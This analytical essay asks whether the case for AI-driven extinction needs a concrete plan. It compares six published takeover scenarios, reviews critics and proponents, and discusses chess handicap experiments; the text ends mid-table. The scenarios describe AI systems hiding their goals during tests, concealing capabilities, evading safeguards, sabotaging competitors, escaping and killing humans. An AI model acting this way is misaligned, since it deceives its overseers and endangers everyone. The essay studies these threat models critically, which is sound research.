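# Does the case for AI-driven extinction need a workable plan?

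## The objection and the argument it is aimed at

AI-driven extinction is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems cause the death of every human. The worry centres on superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it in 2014, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes his judgement that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating such a machine. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. *The Problem*, a summary of its position, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

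People hearing such a number for the first time tend to ask how the AI would do it. Many writers on the subject leave that open, and some critics think this omission defeats the argument. Whether they are right depends on where the method fits in the argument.

### From superintelligence to extinction

Versions differ in detail, but the standard argument has this shape:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
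2. Its goals conflict with ours.
3. If it tried to take over the world or kill everyone, it would succeed.
4. So humanity dies out.

The best-known recent version of the argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and sets out its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence will come because companies are openly trying to build it, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. They argue that its goals will conflict with ours because developers grow these systems instead of designing them. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will end up pursuing.

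*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes final goals from instrumental goals, which are valuable only as means to final ones. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help achieve almost any final goal, so an AI with an odd but harmless-looking aim could still end up competing with people for control.

The remaining claim, the feasibility premise, is that the AI would win. The feasibility objection is that proponents assume this premise and have not shown it, because nobody has described a workable plan. A critic can accept that superintelligence is coming and will be hostile, and still ask why hostility would be enough for it to win. Kraus likewise separates the question "Would misaligned AI actually succeed?" from how hard it is to align AI, which means to give it the goals its makers intend. But doubts about feasibility are also doubts about what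 a hostile AI would do, since an AI that judged its chances to be poor might never attack.

Proponents do offer evidence for the premise. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, and that they point to the speed of computer chips, their larger memory and the ease of copying software. MIRI adds that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to beating every human player in three days. This is all evidence about thinking. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games against itself without touching anything physical. Killing everyone on Earth has no fixed rules and can't be practised that way. Kraus replies to the whole line of reasoning that intelligence is not the same as power.

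Some of the disagreement also comes from definitions. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A system that meets that definition outclasses human armies, so the feasibility premise is nearly true by definition, and the dispute becomes whether anyone will build such a system. An older version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has a milder form of this problem. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the systems in his argument outperform the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. If superintelligence means only superior cognitive work, the case still needs an argument that such work would be enough to defeat humanity.

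In informal debate, people often give no argument for the feasibility premise, the claim that an AI would succeed. A commenter under *The bullseye framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong against the case for doom, summarized the standard argument as "Something smarter than you will wind up doing whatever it wants." That sentence assumes the AI will succeed. There is some broader evidence that speakers leave premises like this unstated. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used an ensemble of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts, with the premises behind them, from the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims implicit, against less than a tenth of their factual ones. On extinction risk, causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, while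 differences over values made up about a ninth. The study covers only one podcast, and its figure for implicit claims includes every AI topic discussed there. Still, the feasibility premise is both a causal claim and a forecast, and the two sides disagreed most often over claims of those kinds.

### What "winning" could mean

The jump from "it would succeed" to "humanity dies out" hides another step, because an AI could succeed at several different things:

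- **Human extinction** is the death of every human being.
- **A catastrophe with survivors** may kill most people, or end industrial civilisation for good, but some humans live through it.
- **AI takeover** means that AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies.
- **Disempowerment** means that humans stay alive but permanently lose real influence over their future.

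Extinction, takeover and disempowerment can overlap or follow one another. A takeover might end in extinction, or it might leave billions of people alive under machine rule. Disempowerment can also happen without a dramatic takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gradual route in which people delegate more and more decisions until they have no realistic way back. The common phrase "existential risk" blurs these distinctions, since MIRI explains it as the risk of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

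Proponents usually appeal to resources to explain how takeover would lead to extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the expectation that an uncontrolled superintelligence would eventually divert resources away from human use, and that this would probably end human life. On this account, people die because nothing protects them. The AI doesn't need to hate anyone, but it must have taken control first.

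Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. To show that AI-driven extinction is feasible, an argument therefore has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible war or a collapse of communications doesn't explain that.

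Even careful writers switch between these outcomes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) begins with the warning that AI could cause human extinction and offers five stories in answer to a common response, "But how?" However, it defines an omnicidal event as one in which "all or almost all" humans die, and most of the stories stop short of everyone dying. One ends in a war that kills almost everyone, and another with most humans dead within months. A third is introduced as a scenario in which all humans die but ends with the death of "most remaining humans". Only the story in which the AI itself intends the killing clearly ends with everyone dead. Critch and Tsimerman want to prevent all of these futures, and the difference hardly matters for that purpose. But as answers to how AI could cause extinction, most of the stories leave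 out how the last survivors would die, which is possibly the hardest part to explain.

The same shift from catastrophe to extinction happens with quoted probabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as the example. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone, but the paper soon turns to what "avoiding extinction" would require.

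### Two posts from June 2022

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place. AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means an AI with human-level ability in all areas, though people in these arguments often use the term for something far stronger. Two days later a user called mukashi replied with "We will be around in 30 years" and, the same day, "Why I don't believe in doom". Neither post was popular. The first had a score of 12, compared with 940 for Yudkowsky's essay, but it drew 205 comments, many about who had to prove what.

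mukashi had three complaints. The scenarios on offer involved nanobots or biotechnology, and "I am yet to see a believable description of how this takes place." (Nanobots belong to molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely, and Yudkowsky's best-known sketch relies on them.) When pressed for details, proponents said that an AGI could think of plans humans can't, which mukashi called technically true but "a cheap argument that can be used for almost anything". Underneath both lay the assumption that an AGI would be "automatically almighty" and could take over within hours or days. mukashi thought this unfalsifiable, because anyone who doubts it can be told that they don't know what an AGI would do.

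mukashi concedes that AGI will probably arrive soon and be extremely powerful, that it might kill large numbers of people, and that somebody will probably use it as a weapon. mukashi also calls safety research "super important" and accepts the two main theses behind the standard argument. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. Orthogonality is the thesis that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

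Mukashi denies that, some time in the next decade or two, one AGI will wipe out humanity so fast that nobody can respond. This claim is narrow, so the denial would still be correct if the killing took decades, required several AIs, or left a few thousand survivors. One commenter doubted that anybody had claimed extinction within months. Even the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, as Kraus summarises it, includes a plague that lasts for years.

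mukashi had a reason to care about speed, however. If the first AGI does not win within weeks, people have time to build others and put them to work on safety. A commenter replied that aligning an AI might be much harder than finding a way to kill humanity, in which case extra time would favour the AI. mukashi answered that nobody had demonstrated this either, and on the evidence in that thread mukashi was right.

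Both sides did less well in the argument over the burden of proof. One commenter asked whether mukashi had spent five minutes imagining how to seize control as an AGI, and objected to treating a task as impossible just because nobody had described how to do it. mukashi had tried, but only came up with plans that would probably end with the AGI being disconnected. Someone then asked the commenter to spend five minutes imagining how an AGI might fail. The commenter said every reason that came to mind involved "the AGI being stupider than me". Five minutes of imagination settles very little in either direction. mukashi's charge of unfalsifiability also applies somewhat to mukashi's own position. Asked in the second post what evidence would change the author's mind, mukashi replied that nobody could tell a doomed world from a safe one beforehand.

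### How much the objection claims

The posts mix three claims of very different strength, and a reply that defeats one of them can leave another untouched.

The mildest version of the objection is that the feasibility premise is unproven because nobody has described a workable plan. Kraus holds roughly this view, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a vivid case for doom "but not a knockdown argument". This version is hard to deny, and it matters for anyone as confident as MIRI. If extinction could only happen in the way the standard argument describes, a 90% chance of extinction requires at least 90% confidence in the feasibility premise, given the premises before it. The objection has much less force against someone who puts the risk at 5%. Kraus agrees and adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

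mukashi also makes a bolder claim, that the missing plan is itself evidence that no plan exists, since "the absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This lowers the probability of success, where the claim about proof only says that nobody has established it. How far it lowers it depends on whether people would have found a plan, and told others, if there were one to find. They might not have looked very hard. They might also have kept quiet, because a workable plan would be an information hazard, true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. The usual reply from proponents is Vingean uncertainty, which means being confident that a more capable agent will reach its goal while being unable to predict how.

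The most ambitious claim is that specific obstacles make every plan unlikely to work. mukashi asks to see a plan with a high chance of killing everyone and almost no margin for error or retaliation, and says that every plan has many parts that can go wrong. Commenters point out that new technology needs repeated physical trials, that many designs fail on the first few tries, and that the trials would have to go unnoticed. Computers would also still need electricity and factories after the people who run them are gone. Kraus adds that defenders can tighten security at AI companies and laboratories, that cheaper models can monitor a powerful one, and that billions of other AI agents may stand in its way.

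Unlike the argument from a missing plan, this one depends on facts about engineering, biology and human organisation, so evidence can count for or against it. It also has the heaviest burden of proof, because a superintelligence would not be limited to published scenarios, and showing that one of them would fail is therefore not enough. One of mukashi's critics argued in the second thread that the relevant chance of success is that of the AGI's version of the plan, which may be better than anything its human readers could write down.

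## What published scenarios spell out and what they assume

Several proponents have published scenarios, so readers can check the charge that they take feasibility for granted. José Luis Ricón did some of this checking in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on his blog, Nintil. He looked for articles on the claim that an AGI would win and found fewer than he expected. Authors "often assert" it without much detail. When they explain it, they tend to mention nanotechnology, an AI that keeps improving itself, or an ability to convince anyone of anything.

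Ricón also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who said in 2019 that the writing on such disasters was still mostly Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Garfinkel found their toy scenarios hard to translate into anything "recognizably plausible", partly because they depended on a single system leaping ahead very suddenly. He also faulted the critics, since hardly any sceptical expert had written out, point by point, where the argument went wrong.

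A complete plan for killing everyone would have five parts: designing a method, physically producing it, delivering it to every human, concealing the preparations, and keeping the AI's own machines running once the people are gone. Six well-known scenarios published between 2014 and 2025 differ a lot in which parts they cover.

### Six scenarios

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that is far better than people at research, strategy, hacking and persuasion prepares in secret until it is strong enough to act openly. It may then strike at everyone at once, or ignore people and cover the planet with its own industry until nobody can live there. Bostrom argues most carefully about the secret phase. A weak AI with hostile goals has good reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals. He says much less about the killing itself, which depends on technology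 that the AI invents along the way.

The scenario in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) is only a few sentences long. The AI gets an unwitting person to help with an early step, which leads to tiny machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning a real superintelligence would do at least this well. He picked nanotechnology because other people had already analysed what such machines could physically do. Even if that analysis is right, it doesn't explain how anyone would get the first one to work.

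Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities, not superintelligence, could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons, working from property that officially belongs to a human, where the authorities would find it hard to spot the danger. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so his argument doesn't need a way for AIs to kill every last person.

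Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, published a report the same year on how ordinary commercial training could end in takeover. In its scenario, an imaginary company trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, then runs so many copies that decades of innovation happen in months. Much of the report is about Alex's motives and why nobody would notice them. Trainers reward whatever looks good to them, so Alex learns to behave well wherever they can check. Once the copies do most of the world's research, Cotra expects them to be capable of a coup, possibly a violent one, but she says little about how they would carry it out. Ricón considers her report and Karnofsky's essay good attempts at a concrete case.

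*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells its story almost month by month and has two endings. In the darker one, a company automates AI research. Its leaders press on despite evidence that their latest model is deceiving them, because China is close behind, and governments let the AIs build a robot economy. The AIs kill people only after they can supply and repair themselves. They use biological weapons, then hunt down the survivors with drones. Few published scenarios include a separate step for killing survivors of the main attack.

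The last of the six is the Sable story, which fills one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, quotes the set-up. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. If each step of Sable's reasoning counts as one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much. Sable could prove a famous mathematical conjecture during the run but chooses not to, because the proof would attract attention.

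Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, retells the rest in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Sable escapes, gathers money, computers and devoted human helpers, and starts building laboratories and robot factories. It doesn't kill everyone yet, because nobody would be left to keep the power on and maintain the data centres. Instead it releases a disease that makes society depend on AI for treatments and to make up for lost work. Eventually Sable has enough robots, or invents nanotechnology, and no longer needs people. It then either kills them directly or expands its industry until they die as a side effect.

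The table marks a step as "argued" if the scenario gives reasons why the AI could manage it and deals with at least one serious obstacle, "sketched" if the scenario describes the step without defending it, "assumed" if the scenario relies on the step but hardly describes it, and "absent" if the step plays no part. The marks apply only to the scenarios, and some of their authors defend particular steps elsewhere.

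| Scenario | Design | Production | Delivery | Concealment | Operation without humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Assumed. The AI is superhuman at inventing technology, so it invents what it needs. | Sketched. It works through people first and advanced manufacturing later, with no account of the time this takes. | Sketched. It strikes everywhere at once, or its industry destroys the human habitat. | Argued. A weak AI gains by behaving well, so tests would miss its goals. | Assumed. Its factories already work by the time people die. |
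| "AGI Ruin", 2022 | Sketched. Yudkowsky cites work on what is physically possible, which leaves out how to get there. | Sketched. A person helps at the start, then machines build machines. | Sketched. Self-copying machines spread worldwide. | Sketched. The helper knows nothing and the machines wait. | Assumed. The AI becomes independent of human infrastructure, with no description of its own. |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Assumed. He argues for a huge research workforce but doesn't show that it would find a method. | Sketched. Human allies and robots make military equipment. | Absent. Defeat can mean containing people instead of killing them. | Sketched. Human ownership hides AI sites, but he doesn't test this against a determined search. | Assumed. Someone or something keeps the AI sites running. |
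| Cotra, 2022 | Assumed. Much faster research makes powerful technology available. | Assumed. The copies already work throughout the economy. | Absent. The report ends in takeover. | Argued. Training rewards good behaviour wherever people can check. | Assumed. AIs do most of the important work before the coup. |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Assumed. The weapons are ready when the AIs want them. | Argued. The authors estimate how fast converted car factories could make robots. | Sketched. One attack kills most people and drones find the rest. | Sketched. People see warning signs, and competition makes them carry on. | Argued. A robot economy, with estimates of its growth, comes before the killing. |
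| Sable, 2025 | Sketched. Sable builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. | Sketched. Helpers and stolen money get laboratories and factories started. | Sketched. The disease leaves survivors, and the final killing could happen in several ways. | Argued. The book explains how Sable gets past particular safeguards and why it hides its ability. | Sketched. Sable waits for robots or nanotechnology, but the story doesn't show that either would be enough. |

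Five of the thirty marks are "argued", and three of those are for concealment. No scenario argues for its design or delivery step. These authors do think about feasibility, some of them at length, but their best arguments are about how training shapes an AI and how many copies a computer can run, which are questions about AI, the subject they know. The steps that would kill people depend on biology, manufacturing and logistics, and the scenarios mostly describe those steps without arguing that they would work.

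The two scenarios from 2025 explain more fully than the older ones how an AI could survive without us. In both, the AI waits until machines can replace human workers. But preparing for longer gives people more time to discover what is going on. In *AI 2027*, people build the robots willingly, in factories everyone can see, so the AIs have to hide only their intentions.

### Reviewers on the 2025 book

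Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed on whether feasibility was its best argument or its worst. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* counts it as the strongest. That review describes a superintelligence that is smarter than any human who has ever lived, can do anything any human has ever done, and carries out long-term plans. Like MIRI's definition, this description already includes most of the feasibility premise. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to a similar problem in the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. This definition merges understanding a thing with being able to act on it, which are different abilities.

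In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee calls the step from superhuman intelligence to power over the physical world the weakest part of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He expects fast progress in AI and agrees that developers can't design AI models to follow instructions predictably. But he thinks this unpredictability also counts against the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some systems, such as trained AIs and evolved animals, are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, however clever. They also guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new forms of life in less than a week. Lee replies that if living things are as unpredictable as the book says, even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

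Lee also points out that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The Manhattan Project's physicists were more intelligent than the politicians they worked for, yet the politicians stayed in charge, because building the bomb took resources that only a government could mobilise. And people could ask other AIs for help, so the rogue AI would have to beat humans advised by the second-best AI.

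The Sable story addresses most of this. Sable collects resources before it acts and quietly sabotages Galvanic's competitors. But these are events in a story, and they don't show that a real AI could do the same. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that point separately in a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter covers how an AI could threaten us from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Lee evidently read it and remained unconvinced.

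Other reviewers complained more broadly that the book is thin. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls its argument urgent but "not well developed". Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found "premises that aren't fully explained". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply that found her review disappointing, still agrees that details matter. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables where readers would expect evidence. These criticisms cover the whole book, much of which is about the AI's goals, so they address feasibility less directly than Lee's does.

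Alexander objects to the plot of the Sable story. Sable becomes dangerous through "parallel scaling", a technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. Alexander doubts that anything like this exists yet. He thinks it makes the story favour the authors' expectation that one AI will turn dangerous very suddenly, over a world where many competing AIs improve over years. He also thinks the hacking and the disease give readers more chances to call the story crazy. He finds them unnecessary because he expects people to hand the economy to AI for ordinary commercial reasons, as they do in *AI 2027*.

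The video version partly tests this criticism, since its makers dropped parallel scaling. AI in Context explains that their Sable runs as many separate copies and resembles a scaled-up version of current language models. The plot still works without parallel scaling, but removing one doubtful assumption doesn't settle whether the events are likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different reason for the pace. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence. The book's website gives a short answer for why only one AI in the story is as smart as Sable: "In part because it's realistic." Alexander and Lee dispute this very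 assumption. A fast jump by a single AI would also make the feasibility premise much easier to defend, so Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics are partly arguing about how AI will develop.

### Marcus on AI 2027

Alexander may prefer the handover in *AI 2027*, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario gives no causal mechanism for the arrival of an AI that nobody can defend against. Five systems appear one after another, each more impressive than the last, and Marcus finds the explanations for the jumps vague or empty. He complains that the scenario switches to politics whenever the engineering gets difficult, so that readers learn about a new system from a briefing to the president instead of from an account of how it works.

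Marcus also says the scenario merely assumes that car factories could readily switch to making robots. This is a little harsh, because the scenario does include an estimate of the output, which is why the table marks the step as argued. But the estimate relies on superintelligent planners and cooperative governments, and a factory that has never made a robot may run into delays that no planner foresees.

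Most of his criticism, however, is about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Someone could accept all of that criticism and still believe that a superintelligence built decades later would defeat us. He comes closer to addressing the feasibility premise when he lists what a serious analysis would have to estimate, including the chance that humans would be defeated without fighting back.

To show how unlikely the whole scenario is, he supposes that it needs eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies the chances to get about 4 in 100 billion. He chose the 5% for illustration, and the independence is doubtful, since an AI that had mastered research would probably find several of the later steps easier. The result also covers only this particular scenario, and extinction by any route could be much more likely.

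### Why proponents keep it short

Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with Marcus that any one script is improbable. In the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction", and that after a few choices, each plausible by itself, the exact path is already very unlikely. A story that needs three events can't be more likely than one that needs only the first. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often feel the opposite, because vivid detail makes a story seem more believable. A longer scenario might therefore convince more readers while being less likely to come true.

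Some readers have also objected to too much detail. In a 2013 comment that Nintil collects, a LessWrong user called leplen agreed that nanotechnology was a needless and "burdensome detail" in arguments about AI. Proponents have therefore been criticized for giving both too little detail and too much. These complaints are compatible, because a reader can want better reasons to think that a step is possible without caring which technology performs it.

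The authors' main defence is that the ending is easier to predict than the route. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you pick this setup?*, they suggest three other ways in which such a story could begin:

- Researchers have a breakthrough in memory or learning.
- Progress stalls for years, until someone finds a better algorithm.
- AI improves slowly, with no breakthrough at all, until one day the AIs could cut humanity out of the loop if they coordinated.

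They say that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, but that they had neither the time nor the space for them, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

All three alternatives describe how dangerous AI arrives, but none offers a new answer to how it would kill everyone or manage without human workers. Having many routes helps only if they don't all depend on the same doubtful step. If a hundred routes all need robots that can run a power grid alone, and the chance of such robots is 20%, then together the routes have at most a 20% chance of working. Of the six scenarios, each one that ends in extinction has the AI outliving us, so it needs machinery that can run without people.

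Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call the technology in their ending "all speculative, in a sense" in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of what physics allows. That may be right in the long run, but even with perfect knowledge of those limits, we wouldn't know how many prototypes would fail along the way or whether people would notice in the meantime.

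They also invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything turns out well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone sure of a happy ending. Critics who doubt that extinction is feasible need to show much less, only that the AI would fail somewhere or leave some people alive. They can list many ways the AI could fail without knowing which one would happen, just as proponents list many ways it could succeed.

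The information hazard also gives proponents a good reason to withhold any workable plan they know of. Publishing one would immediately help anyone who wanted to commit mass murder, even without a superintelligence. An author who found such a plan should not publish it to win an argument. This weakens mukashi's inference that no plan exists because none has been published, since a proponent who was hiding a plan would not publish one either.

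For the same reason, silence can't count as evidence that a plan exists. The secrecy defence excuses only some of the gaps in the table. Detail would be most dangerous in the design and delivery steps, and unsurprisingly nobody argues those in public. But an account of how robots would maintain power stations, mines and chip factories seems unlikely to help a murderer, and only *AI 2027* seriously attempts one. Secrecy also doesn't excuse leaving it unclear whether a scenario ends in takeover or extinction.

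### What a critic can fairly ask for

A proponent can say a good deal about whether AI-driven extinction is feasible without publishing instructions for it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes estimating how long an AI would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need, and says that almost nobody is doing so. Such estimates don't require knowing how a superintelligence would think. If a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could build something within a few years, smarter ones could too. If those AIs would fail, it becomes clearer how much of the argument depends on abilities beyond theirs.

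*The industrial explosion* does something like this for production. It argues that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, followed by robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, and then nanotechnology. The figures may be wrong, but engineers can compare them with the record of real factories. Cotra has since described a usable standard for operation without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. A proponent can say when AI might meet that standard, and why, without mentioning a weapon.

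Another approach is to leave out the most doubtful abilities. Ricón assumes no advanced nanotechnology, no runaway self-improvement, and no persuasion beyond what the best human con artist could manage. He gives his AI an openly hostile goal so that he can consider its capabilities alone. He imagines a company like Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than normal people. He judges that this would be enough to threaten humanity's existence, "if allowed enough time". That judgement is an intuition, and the condition about time is vague, but he states his assumptions clearly enough for critics to dispute them.

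Ricón's essay also has an example of how useful a concrete claim can be. Some scenarios have an AI copy itself all over the internet. Ricón replied that this was unlikely at first, because large models need far more memory than ordinary computers have. Readers of his draft answered that engineers could compress the models, or spread the work over many machines more efficiently than he supposed. Ricón admitted that he didn't know that research well enough to be sure. They didn't settle the question, but by the end they were disagreeing about something that people can measure.

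Critics can't fairly demand that a single scenario be likely, since no detailed story about the future would meet that standard. They should also say which step they doubt and what evidence would change their minds, which mukashi couldn't do. A small group of biologists, engineers and security specialists could privately review the parts that are too dangerous to publish, then report only whether they found a step that looked impossible and roughly how much time and equipment the other steps would take. Even a negative verdict would apply only to the plans the reviewers saw.

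## Predicting success without knowing the method

Proponents would add that a superintelligence would probably use a plan that reviewers had not seen. They think this hardly matters, because people can often predict that a more capable agent will win without knowing how. If they are right, the case for extinction doesn't require anyone to name a plan, and failing to name one doesn't make us safer.

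In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to play as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict who will win. They argue that, likewise, as AIs that act in the real world get smarter, their actions become harder to predict and their success becomes easier to predict.

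### Sure of the ending, unsure of the route

Vingean uncertainty is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He never wrote his story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that sets out many of Yudkowsky's ideas, makes the concept more exact with a thought experiment about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

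Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you would expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should worry, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the game's result therefore depends on how the program chooses its moves, which your forecasts of individual moves don't capture.

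So it is consistent to be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about, but it is harder to know when to be sure. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, but it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov only in a rematch, in 1997. That was the first time a program had won a classical match, played at slow tournament speed, against a top player, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). We are sure that Stockfish will win because chess programs have repeatedly beaten strong players since then, whereas no superintelligence has a track record.

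Surprising behaviour isn't a sign of superiority. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can baffle people who are more competent than it is overall, just because it searches among options they find hard to think about.

A stronger version of the claim is that we might not recognise the winning action even if someone showed it to us. *Strong uncontainability*, a page on LessWrong, gives the example of asking somebody in the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool a house. They could suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even an exact blueprint wouldn't persuade them, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a motor. If a superintelligence is as far ahead of us as the 20th century was of the 10th, experts could study a workable plan and reject it.

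But the 20th century had industry as well as knowledge. An engineer who travelled back to the 10th century would have no compressor, motor or power supply for an air conditioner. Ricón makes a similar point in Nintil about an AGI sent to 17th-century London, which he thinks could be severely constrained. A real AGI would arrive in a world with modern industry, but people would own that industry at first.

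### Playing with missing pieces

An ordinary chess game starts with equal forces. A hostile AI would start with far fewer resources, as Lee argued, so the fairer comparison is a game in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

mukashi raised this in *Why I don’t believe in doom* with AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that taught itself Go and chess. In Go, a weaker player can receive extra stones at the start. mukashi argued that even a godlike opponent with infinite computing power couldn't beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero received twenty. Nobody can run that test, but some handicap must be large enough, since no amount of skill wins a chess game with only a king. What matters is how large it has to be.

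*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to calculate this for chess. Elo ratings measure chess players' strength, and a player rated 200 higher than an opponent scores about three-quarters of the available points. The post put AlphaZero at about 3500 and estimated that losing its queen would reduce it to about 1500. A grandmaster, the highest rank in chess, is rated roughly 2500 and should therefore reliably beat AlphaZero without its queen.

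The critic titotal, an amateur player with an estimated rating of 1100, tried this in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. On equal terms, titotal's calculated chance of beating Stockfish 14 is about one in a million. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten, mostly thanks to avoiding bad mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. With two bishops missing, the games split about evenly. With one rook missing, titotal needed about twenty games to get a draw and another thirty to get a win.

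titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to go into how the amateur would lose. titotal replied that the amateur wins if the grandmaster's side is short of a queen, and that the same reasoning would have made Stockfish the "obvious" winner of those games too.

Stockfish wasn't built to play without a queen, but volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, for this kind of game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), both from Leela Chess Zero, report its results against large groups of strong players. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives its results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện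 tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, covers its match against Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who advised IBM on Deep Blue.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time control for the human | Leela's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 | VnExpress |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
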